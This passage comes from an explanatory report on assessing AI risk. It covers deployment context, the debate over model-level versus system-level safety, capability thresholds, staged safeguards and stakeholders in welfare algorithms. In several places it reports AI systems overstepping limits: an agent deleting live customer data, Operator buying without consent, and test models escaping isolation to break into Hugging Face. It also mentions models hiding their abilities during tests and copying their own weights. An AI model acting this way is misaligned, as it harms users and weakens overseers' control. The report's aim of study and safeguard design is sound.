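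| Vector | The routes by which harm can enter or spread, such as data, sensors, the model, the interface and updates | A poor microphone, a false statement in the draft, other software that reads the finished note |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language, race and migration status | Patients whose accent or speech impairment the software handles badly |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money, computing power and equipment | Recordings and medical records |

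The description of users and agents needs to specify what each person is supposed to do. Companies often say that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the system's decisions. Khlaaf objects that this can shift accountability onto that person without specifying their role, and so lists nine possible roles, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, or slowing the process down. A physician who has two minutes per note might be able to take responsibility for each note but not correct it.

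In computer security, a "vector" is a route of attack. Khlaaf uses the term more widely, to cover the path of information from where a system collects it to where somebody acts on the output. The categories overlap, and data appears under both vectors and assets. This overlap is useful because the same recording can both cause errors in the note and be stolen. An assessor has to go through every category, including those that do not seem to involve a risk.

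Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without specifying a domain. Each application brings its own hazards, and the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in different applications. A general model has no definite list of applications, so an assessor could never finish listing its hazards. Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation, in which an authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No authority certifies a "generic" vehicle that could be a glider or a lorry. Similarly, an assessor can evaluate a model for one task without evaluating it for every conceivable task.

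The comparison with aircraft shows why an assessment needs to state a domain. It also shows that a domain can cover many deployments, because one type certificate applies to every aircraft built to the design, whichever airline flies it. An assessment of note-drafting software could likewise serve many clinics. But airlines can expect the same design to fly in much the same way, while the sepsis model performed quite differently from one hospital to the next. A shared assessment of an AI system therefore also needs a local check.

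The argument also applies to a model's overall risk. But an assessor might still be able to test a general model for one specified danger, such as helping someone build a weapon, without knowing where it will run.

### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues single out three features of a deployment environment. They chose them for their bearing on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, but the features also help with more ordinary failures:

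- Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI system interacts with. Energy grids and financial systems are highly critical.
- Access covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud computing account.
- Permissions are the specific actions the system has authority to take, such as running code or making payments.

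Suppose an online shop uses the same model for a customer-service chatbot and for a software agent that maintains its website. The chatbot answers questions about deliveries. It can only read the shop's help pages and reply. If it makes a mistake, a customer may miss the deadline for returning a coat. The agent can change and delete records in the live database that holds every order, so a mistake could stop the shop from trading.

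*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes the same difference in general terms: a chatbot's unsafe behaviour is often harmful text, while an agent may leak private data or overwrite files. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud infrastructure could create new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine. A customer-service chatbot has no way to do either.

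An accident much like the imagined one happened in April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that an AI agent had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while people online blamed Crane. Whoever was at fault, writing a description of the deployment beforehand would have raised questions such as whether the agent needed to be able to delete live data for its task.

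Access and permissions are easy to confuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which calls access "affordances", uses a social media site to show the difference. An AI system may be able to open the site and read posts but not have permission to publish. Or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site, so the permission has no effect until somebody connects the system. For each form of access, the *Playbook* recommends asking whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. Permissions should then be the minimum the task needs.

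An agent may also be technically able to do things it has been told not to do. The *Playbook* recounts that a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and Operator bought it, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything. That limit depended on the model following its training, whereas withholding payment details would have prevented the purchase regardless of how the model behaved. What an agent can technically do is therefore worth recording separately from what its developer or user has told it not to do.

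The three features are a poor guide to harm that comes through advice. A medical chatbot for the public can wrongly tell someone who needs emergency care to rest, as the British trial showed. But because it only writes text, it has little access and almost no permissions, and an assessor using the three features would judge it about as safe as the shop's chatbot. The assessor could count a person's decision about seeking care as a critical process under criticality, but Bengio and colleagues' examples are infrastructure. Khlaaf's category of users and agents would lead the assessor to the patient more directly. But Khlaaf's taxonomy dates from 2023, before agents were common, and has no separate heading for permissions, so a deployer of an agent that deals with the public would need both lists.

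### Hard cases

McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in either a care home or a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably. The safeguards would include a limit on the force it can apply and particular attention to the reliability of its control software. In the factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

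The assessment made for the robot in the care home might not cover hazards in the factory, such as an engineer having an arm inside the machine. Someone moving the robot could overlook this because factory workers are sturdier than care-home residents, which might make the old assessment seem more than strict enough. An intended purpose such as "lifting and carrying indoors" would cover both places, so it would not show that the safeguards had to change. A description that named the people near the robot and what they do there would show the need for that change.

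#### Components without a context

Suppliers often don't know what their product will become part of. The car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 allows for this with the "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyse independently of its use. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric vehicles, which a carmaker could install in several ways:

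- one motor for each of the four wheels
- one motor on the rear axle and one for each front wheel
- one motor on the rear axle only
- one motor for each rear wheel only

The same fault can affect each arrangement differently. If one of two rear motors cuts out, the car may pull to one side, while a car with a single motor on the axle would probably just lose power. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which McDermid and colleagues say is more complex than analysing one actual design.

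A general-purpose model is a component of this kind that can be used in far more than four arrangements. Its supplier can't analyse them all, but can state its assumptions about the system around the model, for instance that a qualified person will read every output. The deployer then has to check whether those assumptions hold.

#### Users and data that change

A description that is accurate when written can be wrong a year later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, the deployer's safety case still describes the old system.

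The setting can also change while the system stays the same. If a hospital closed its maternity unit and opened a ward for older people, its sepsis model would raise more false alarms. This would not be a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, because the European Commission's text uses that term for important unplanned changes to the AI system itself. The Act deals with changes in the setting through post-market monitoring, in which providers collect information about their systems in use and look for problems that need correcting.

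Monitoring works better if the description includes something measurable. If it says "adult inpatients, about a fifth of them over 69", somebody comparing it with the hospital's records after the new ward opens would notice that it is no longer true. They would not notice the change if it said only "adult inpatients", which would still be accurate. The *Playbook* recommends reassessing a deployment whenever its risk profile changes and also at set intervals, which matter because a gradual change may go unnoticed.

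#### Uses that the maker disclaims

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a provider that wants to exclude a use has to do so clearly and consistently in everything it publishes. For example, the provider of a writing assistant could not rely on terms of service that forbid its use in hiring if its advertisements show a manager ranking job applications. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, which brings legal duties.

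The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that users of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot define the intended purpose by deciding what to use them for. The wording of the AI Act goes against this, because it ties the intended purpose to what the provider intends and has published. But DLA Piper is right that the provider of a general tool often can't know what a particular customer does with it, so an assessor needs the deployer's account of how the tool is being used as well as the provider's account of what it is for.

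A harder case is when the provider excludes a use everywhere, and means it, but people still use the tool that way. The AI Act's term for this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A disclaimer may reduce such use, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects still loses the job, even if the terms of service prohibit that use. To estimate risk, a provider should therefore describe the uses it expects as well as the uses it wants.

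#### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download, modify and run them. The developer of such an open-weight model can't describe the model's deployment environment because there may be thousands. Tse and colleagues note that the same model may end up in healthcare, finance or a personal project, under different regulations and with different users, and that the developer can't observe any of this. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can monitor use and set conditions, but Tse and colleagues add that even this company sees little of what its customers do with the output.

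They recommend that developers of open-weight models assess a range of possible modified versions, including the worst case, before release. Whether open-weight models need stricter limits than other models is a separate question. A developer can also keep the operational context fixed for a time by delaying the release of the weights. The developer of GLM-5.3 first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

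By contrast, a hospital that deploys an open-weight model on its own computers can describe its deployment as fully as any other hospital can. It has an advantage, because the model stays the same until the hospital replaces it. But the hospital also keeps any flaw that the developer has since corrected, unless it installs the new version.

### How detailed a description should be

A broad description can hide large differences in risk. The *Playbook* compares two military systems, one that scans and transcribes archive documents and one that helps to select targets. Only the second is a high-stakes deployment. Khlaaf's 17 fields of application are just as broad on their own, so Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use within them.

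Describing contexts in more detail takes more work, however. If a hospital group has four hospitals, uses a model for six tasks and has three kinds of staff working with it, there are 72 combinations to describe. Few organisations could assess 72 deployments properly, and the rest might copy the same text from one form to the next.

Narrow descriptions also leave less evidence for each assessment. At the rates in the Boston sepsis study, a hospital would need about 1,400 visits by patients over 69 to observe 100 cases, but about 14,000 by patients under 34. If it also divided the younger patients by ward, it might need years to tell whether the model worked for those in any one ward.

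A reasonable rule is to split a description when its parts would need different safeguards. The care home and the factory need separate descriptions under this rule, and so do the older and younger sepsis patients, since the model failed them in different ways. Two similar wards whose staff would respond to an alert in the same way can share a description. However, an assessor may not know that two settings need different safeguards until after assessing them, so a deployer would have to start with a fairly broad description and divide it when errors or complaints cluster in one part.

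Even a well-chosen set of separate descriptions can miss a danger that the deployments share. Engineers use the term "common mode failure" when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, for example because they contain the same software. If the hospital group's six tasks all depend on one model, a faulty update could disrupt all six at once, while each assessment might have assumed that staff could fall back on one of the other five.

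## Whether safety can be a property of the model

If one faulty update can disrupt six deployments, part of the risk comes from the model they share. Some dangers might depend so heavily on the model that an assessor could rate them without knowing anything about its deployment. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor deny this for most kinds of misuse. They argue that asking whether a model is safe is not meaningful without specifying a setting.

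### Why a model often cannot recognise misuse

Someone might ask a language model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are in the attached file. A manager might send this email, and so might a criminal who has hidden malicious software in the attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the harmful part of a phishing email is the attachment or the linked web page, so the harmful and harmless uses call for the same output from the model.

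The model also can't tell the two uses apart, because the criminal doesn't need to show it the attachment and can give any reason for wanting the email. A developer could guarantee that a model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing any emails, including the manager's. Better training doesn't solve this, because the criminal hasn't tricked the model into breaking a rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They argue that disinformation is similar, because a model that refused to write anything false would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could then add misleading context.

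Narayanan and Kapoor admit a few exceptions, where content is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images of people who have not consented, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the person consented. A developer who wants to prevent such images has to block all intimate images. Many developers do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the trade-off is worthwhile, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify.

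This correction weakens their conclusion more than they acknowledge. If blocking all intimate images is reasonable, then a limit inside the model can make sense even when the model lacks the context. Whether it does depends on how much harm the limit prevents and how many legitimate uses it blocks. Very few people have a legitimate need for instructions on making a virus spread more easily, so refusing all such requests might block little legitimate use.

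The claim that models can't see the context was also more plausible when they only wrote text. An agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords can observe most of the crime. A careful criminal could still divide the work between several agents or do the incriminating part by hand.

The argument is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they accept that studying the model makes sense for harms such as wrong medical or legal advice.

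### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want assessors to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk people already pose with existing models and other technology. The estimate should account for existing defences. A model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already write good ones and scanners catch most of them.

In 2024, they reported that openly released models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for software flaws, but a substantial risk of non-consensual intimate images. On biological weapons, they argued that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen.

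The low estimate for cybersecurity is out of date because models have changed a great deal since it was made. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model could, given suitable tools and access, discover new security flaws and work out how to use them to break into many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction.

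The change in biology is harder to interpret. According to the Singapore Consensus, models now outperform PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and people can consistently get around the models' safeguards. That undermines the claim that models offer no more than a search engine does. But the 2024 argument relied mostly on the difficulty of laboratory work, and a benchmark score doesn't establish that a novice could do that work. The Consensus calls for more "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could otherwise do, and so would directly estimate part of the marginal risk.

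Harmful and harmless uses are still hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) notes that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also help attackers exploit them. A request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. Now that models are stronger, wrongly complying gives attackers more help, and wrongly refusing deprives defenders of a much better tool.

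Marginal risk also has a weakness as a test for release, because the baseline moves with each new model. Suppose each of ten new models raises the chance of a serious attack by 5% compared with the model before it. Each increase is small, but after the tenth release the chance is 63% higher than at the start. Assessors should therefore also track the total increase in risk.

### The case for limits in the model

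Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or its setting. O'Keefe rejects blanket statements that rule out either approach.

O'Keefe is asking a partly different question from Narayanan and Kapoor, who mostly ask where someone can judge safety, while O'Keefe asks where someone should act. A manufacturer can put a child-resistant cap on every bottle of bleach without knowing which homes have children, because the cap is a minor nuisance to adults and could save a child's life. Narayanan and Kapoor also see some use in work on models, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

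O'Keefe's summary understates the case for limits in the model, which starts with the number of users. Suppose a model could help with an attack that would kill thousands of people, and each customer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being someone who would attempt it. The chance that at least one customer would attempt it is about 1% with 100 customers, 63% with 10,000, and almost 100% with 100,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer with many customers can plan for the worst setting without knowing where it will occur.

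A description of the operational context also depends on the deployer's honesty. A hospital has good reason to describe its wards accurately, but a group planning an attack deploys the model itself and will not disclose its plans. Every later safeguard that depends on the deployer's cooperation is then missing, so the developer may be the last party able to prevent the model from helping with the attack.

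This is especially true of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Attackers can remove the safeguards by training the model further, and a single modified copy can then spread to many users. Further training can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, even when the data is harmless.

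The most durable limits therefore keep a model from having a dangerous ability at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two ways to do this. Developers can filter the training data so the model never learns dangerous material, or use "unlearning" to remove knowledge from a trained model. The Singapore Consensus considers careful filtering the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release.

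*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues for hard limits on what a model can do that hold even when someone deliberately tries to get around them. It recommends combining controls on training data, changes to the model, and guardrails around the finished system, because each fails in its own way. It also identifies two unsolved problems. Much dangerous knowledge is useful for legitimate work; for example, a model that knows no virology can't help design a vaccine. A model may also be able to combine harmless pieces of knowledge into the dangerous knowledge that its developer removed.

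A limit in one company's model also doesn't restrict other companies' models. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the capability. A limit on a leading closed model may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair software or improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Both defences are outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor wanted.

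The case for model-level limits is strongest when a model causes harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The problem was the models' own conduct, though their surroundings also mattered, since better isolation might have contained them.

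### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues describe two traditions of safety work that correspond roughly to the two sides of this debate. "Downstream" safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. "Upstream" safety is the work that developers of general-purpose models do on the model itself, such as testing whether it can evade human control or help someone build a bomb.

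Downstream and upstream safety work also differ in method. A downstream engineer traces how a fault could lead to an accident and designs the system so that no single fault can cause one. An upstream developer measures what a model can do, adjusts the model and measures again. McDermid and colleagues know of no underlying science for the upstream approach comparable to the study of cause and effect in engineering.

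The two traditions also work with very different failure rates. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million operations. In the tests that McDermid and colleagues reviewed in 2024, "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, succeeded tens of per cent of the time. The reviewers don't conclude that the models were unacceptable, because that depends on the use. A 20% success rate may be tolerable if a jailbreak makes a recipe assistant swear, but not if it gets the model to give useful help with a nerve agent.

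#### What developers can take from engineers

Engineers' concern with common mode failures also applies to the safeguards around a model. Suppose a developer has three filters and each misses one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. If they all rely on the same model and the same wording gets past each of them, as many as one in ten could get through.

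McDermid and colleagues distrust "deference", a proposed safety argument that relies on an AI adviser's assessment that another AI system is safe. Two models that learned from the same data may have the same blind spots. The concern is more pressing now because leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, according to the Singapore Consensus.

Developers have also begun to borrow the safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI treated a full safety case as a long-term aim and admitted that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

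#### What engineers can take from developers

Downstream engineers need to know how general-purpose models tend to fail, and developers are in the best position to find out. McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team works through a list of prompts such as "omission" (something necessary is missing) and "commission" (something is present that should not be).

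Both prompts apply to the Californian clinic notes: leaving out a symptom is an omission, and adding an instruction to take aspirin is a commission. A developer could report how often its model makes each kind of error, and the hospital could then work out which errors might reach a patient.

The translation is harder for more general weaknesses. For example, models often do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. To apply this to a self-driving car moving from France to Germany, an engineer has to ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since a smaller sign would be legible only from closer. McDermid and colleagues say that developing a systematic method for this needs further research.

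They also propose a modular safety case. The developer would supply the argument about the general-purpose model, and the deployer would fit it into a larger argument about the system. The hospital could then rely on the developer's tests for dangers common to all uses and focus its own effort on dangers specific to its wards.

### How capability thresholds work

Leading developers publish frameworks that follow the upstream approach. A developer chooses a few kinds of severe danger and defines the level of ability in each that would be concerning, then tests its models and adds safeguards when a model reaches that level. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, covered four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, a model acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, and the speeding up of AI research.

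The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

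Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are also rated Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry. These ratings don't depend on how a customer uses the model, so GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical whether a novelist is using it to polish dialogue or a bank is using it to test its defences.

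But these thresholds do take some account of context. OpenAI's description of Astra includes the words "with the right tools and access", so the rating reflects what the model could do in a setting that suits an attacker. Whether someone can create that setting depends on who has access to the model, what they can connect it to and how well their targets defend themselves.

A threshold also depends on how accurately the developer estimates the model's capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. It also decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted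 its models.

Better tests may not fully solve this problem. The Singapore Consensus warns that some models can tell when someone is testing them and may then understate their abilities.

### Permission in stages

OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident, so a framework that began at release would have missed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore describes different safeguards for research, use by staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

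The following comparison draws mainly on a detailed account by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| | Research | Staff use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Training and tests in isolated environments | Employees' everyday work | Work and private use by the public |
| What the model can reach | No live internet | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Whatever users connect it to |
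| Main safeguards | Isolation and monitoring | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation after the event |

OpenAI gives several reasons for strict controls during research, even though no customer can use the model then. The model has not completed its safety training, and it carries out huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Researchers also sometimes use a model on a larger scale than the public does, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

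The risk changes again when staff start to use the model for real work, because it can now reach OpenAI's source code and messages. OpenAI therefore looks especially for signs that the model is sending confidential information out. Before this stage, OpenAI both tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves.

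Once a model is released, people who want to cause harm can use it. OpenAI adds tests by outside experts for its most capable models, and it reviews alerts from staff use. The reviews can delay a release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has postponed several launches, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because the models did not yet meet its safety standards.

The model's abilities may hardly change between these stages, but its access, users and available safeguards do change. The company assesses the model in three broad operational contexts, although its capability thresholds apply to all three.

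#### Access controls

A provider can also obtain some of the information that the model lacks. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak, and to vetted life scientists through a model called Rosalind. A request to find flaws in a program is less worrying when the provider knows it comes from the team responsible for repairing them. This partly solves the phishing problem, because the provider can use information about the user in place of information about the purpose.

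Governments can do the vetting too. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer".

Vetting users is less practical for ordinary tools. Nobody could check the background of everyone who wants help with an email, and a vetted person could still misuse a model or have their password stolen.

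For everyone else, OpenAI relies partly on investigating after the event. Its investigators, both people and AI agents, can combine evidence from several accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected such investigations to be easier than building refusals into a model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together and take time over them. They also thought in 2024 that developers published too little for outsiders to judge how well such monitoring worked.

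#### Open and closed release

Vetting and monitoring depend on the developer's control over access, and publishing the weights ends that control. The same capability is therefore more likely to be misused unchecked in an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues conclude that pre-release tests should trigger safeguards at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

To set that level, they look at four things:

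- the deployment environment
- the people who might misuse the model
- the capability that would help them
- how well society could withstand the attack

Only capability is a property of the model. The developer can't know the deployment environment in advance, but it knows whether it is about to publish the weights, and publishing them is often enough to justify a stricter threshold.

Open release has safety benefits too. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own computers without depending on a few providers. Running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues think misuse of these models is mainly a concern with well-resourced attackers. They leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

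Whether to publish a model's weights therefore depends partly on what else is available. If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, another one may add little risk. If only closed models are as capable, publishing the weights would give that capability to people whom the closed models' providers would have blocked or banned. An assessor can't settle this from the model's test results, which would be the same in both cases.

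### What an assessor can rate in advance

Testing a model in isolation measures its capabilities. A capability can indicate risk when the possible harm is catastrophic, the model meaningfully increases people's ability to cause it, and so many people will have access that one of them may well try. A developer can then justify strong safeguards before it knows of any particular use.

| Danger | What tests of the model can establish | What depends on the setting |
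|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Whether the model produces it, which is enough to require a block | Very little |
| Help with a biological weapon | Whether the model gives better help than other sources | Who has access, their laboratory skills and the screening of DNA orders |
| Attacks on software | Whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws | Whether the user is an attacker or a defender, and how quickly owners repair flaws |
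| Phishing | That the model writes persuasive emails | The sender's purpose and the recipient's email filters |
| Missed sepsis | How the model performed on past patients | How common sepsis is, and whether staff would notice it anyway |

A finding that a model lacks an ability would be more useful across settings than a finding that it has one. A model that can't help make a biological weapon is safe in that respect whether a hospital, a school or a terrorist uses it. But such findings are hard to establish and may not last, because new tools or further training can add abilities after the first tests.

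Ratings for catastrophic dangers are also of little use for predicting ordinary ones. A hospital can learn from Astra's Critical rating that it should protect its own software from attackers who have similar models, but not whether Astra would invent a patient's temperature in a handover note or whether the nurse on duty would notice.

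## Who has a stake in an AI system, and why their views count

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, profits from, makes decisions about or is exposed to an AI system. When a hospital uses AI software to write handover notes, the stakeholders include the hospital that chose it, the nurses who save time by using it, and the patients. If a note contains an invented temperature, the patient may get the wrong treatment despite having had no part in choosing the software.

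The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sorts stakeholders by their relation to the risk. His method, described in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018), starts by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes decisions about it. One person can have several of these roles, so the analyst next looks for ethically troubling combinations. After that, the analyst weighs risks against benefits for each individual and examines how both are distributed.

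Some combinations of these roles are harmless, as when a mountaineer who climbs alone makes the decisions, gets the benefit and takes the risk. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) explains that other combinations make one person dependent on another. For example, a company that runs self-driving taxis decides how the cars behave, while the passengers benefit from the ride and bear the risk. Occasionally the decision-maker takes on a risk for someone else's benefit, as Microsoft did when it promised to pay the legal costs of customers whose work with its AI tools turned out to infringe copyright.

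The most troubling case is when one party makes the decisions and benefits while another bears the risk, because the first party has less reason to be careful. Douglas and colleagues give the example of AI that designs surgical tools for individual patients. The developer profits from the designs, but a flawed one may endanger the worker who 3D-prints the tool. That worker is easy to overlook because the surgeon and the patient come to mind first.

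### The roles in a system that screens benefit claims

From April to July 2023, the city of Amsterdam tested software called Smart Check on live applications for welfare benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the software's official public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Smart Check learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of data, including information about an applicant's housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It labelled each application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement officer then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

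The table applies Hansson's roles to Smart Check. The entries for families, past applicants and staff are inferences from how the software worked.

| Group | Role | What they could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who are entitled to benefits | Exposed, and perhaps beneficiaries | They could face a needless investigation, or avoid one if the software is better than staff at choosing cases |
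| Applicants' partners and children | Exposed | They depend on the same payment |
| People whose past cases trained the model | Exposed | They lose some control over their personal data |
| Staff who handled those past cases | Decision-makers, probably without knowing it | Their old judgements, including mistaken ones, influence new flags |
| Officers who act on the flags | Decision-makers in individual cases, and exposed | They save time, but may take the blame for a bad decision |
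| City officials | Decision-makers and beneficiaries | They save money if the software works and answer for it if it doesn't |
| Taxpayers | Beneficiaries | They pay for fewer unlawful claims |

Most of these people never use Smart Check. A list of users would include the officers but leave out every applicant, as well as the people who prepare training data. In many AI projects, workers are hired to label images or text, but in Amsterdam the labels seem to have come from the city's own case files. An investigator's unusual suspicion of one kind of household could therefore have carried over into the software years later.

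The city trained the officers who act on the flags and gave them written instructions so that they would not trust the software too much. But an officer who overrules a flag and misses a fraud may find the decision harder to explain than an officer who follows a flag and investigates an innocent person. The officers also have useful knowledge because they see which flags turn out to be baseless.

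People can disagree about who benefits. The city argued that applicants gain too, because someone who receives money unlawfully may end up in debt. On that view, an applicant is like a taxi passenger. But an applicant who is entitled to the money and gets only extra scrutiny is more like the worker at the 3D printer. An assessor therefore shouldn't rely on the decision-maker alone to identify the beneficiaries.

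Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from the people and events around it, from safety, which protects the people around a system from the system itself. A fraud check is much like security in its purpose, because it protects public money from dishonest applicants. A team that builds one will naturally think about how applicants might harm the city, and may need a reminder to consider whether the software could harm them.

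### What exposed people know

One argument for including exposed people is that they know about hazards that designers don't. It depends on some hazards appearing only in circumstances that designers rarely encounter, and on the people who live in those circumstances noticing them. If both are true, an assessment made without these people will probably miss some hazards and misjudge how severe others are.

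Denmark pays some benefits only to single people, and its authorities use an algorithm called Really Single to predict whether claimants have a partner. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the algorithm takes account of "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns. A married couple who live apart because of work, or three generations who share a flat, could tell a designer why this might lead to mistakes.

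The severity of a harm can be even harder for outsiders to judge. One person living under the Danish checks told Amnesty International that it was like "sitting at the end of the gun". Amsterdam called needless investigations "annoying", in the machine-translated English of the Dutch register. The two systems are different, and an interview chosen by a campaigning organisation may not be typical. But the Danish interviewee would strongly disagree with a designer who counted only wrongful refusals and so recorded no harm when an investigation ended in approval.

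Designers might try to imagine welfare claimants' views instead of asking for them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well people can do this. In the British study, 1,462 people considered AI that would decide claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. In most options, the AI was faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people. Some participants rated their own willingness to let the AI decide, from 0 to 100. Others predicted the ratings of the opposite group, claimants or non-claimants, and could earn money for accuracy.

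Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by an average of 4.2 points. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits in the past or knew a current claimant. A design team therefore can't assume that a member who used to be on benefits will speak accurately for today's claimants.

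These errors are small, and they concern people's preferences rather than their knowledge of hazards. The asymmetry was also weaker in an American sample where nobody was paid for accuracy. In that sample, non-claimants guessed 6.4 points too high and claimants 4.8 points too low.

People can report a hazard only if they know about it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, studied a welfare system in a major European city that scored people on details ranging from their mental health history to the languages they spoke. Few of the people it flagged for investigation realised that software had scored them. The rest could have described the investigation but not what caused it. An assessor who wants to learn from such people may first have to tell them that the system exists.

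#### The objection from lay error

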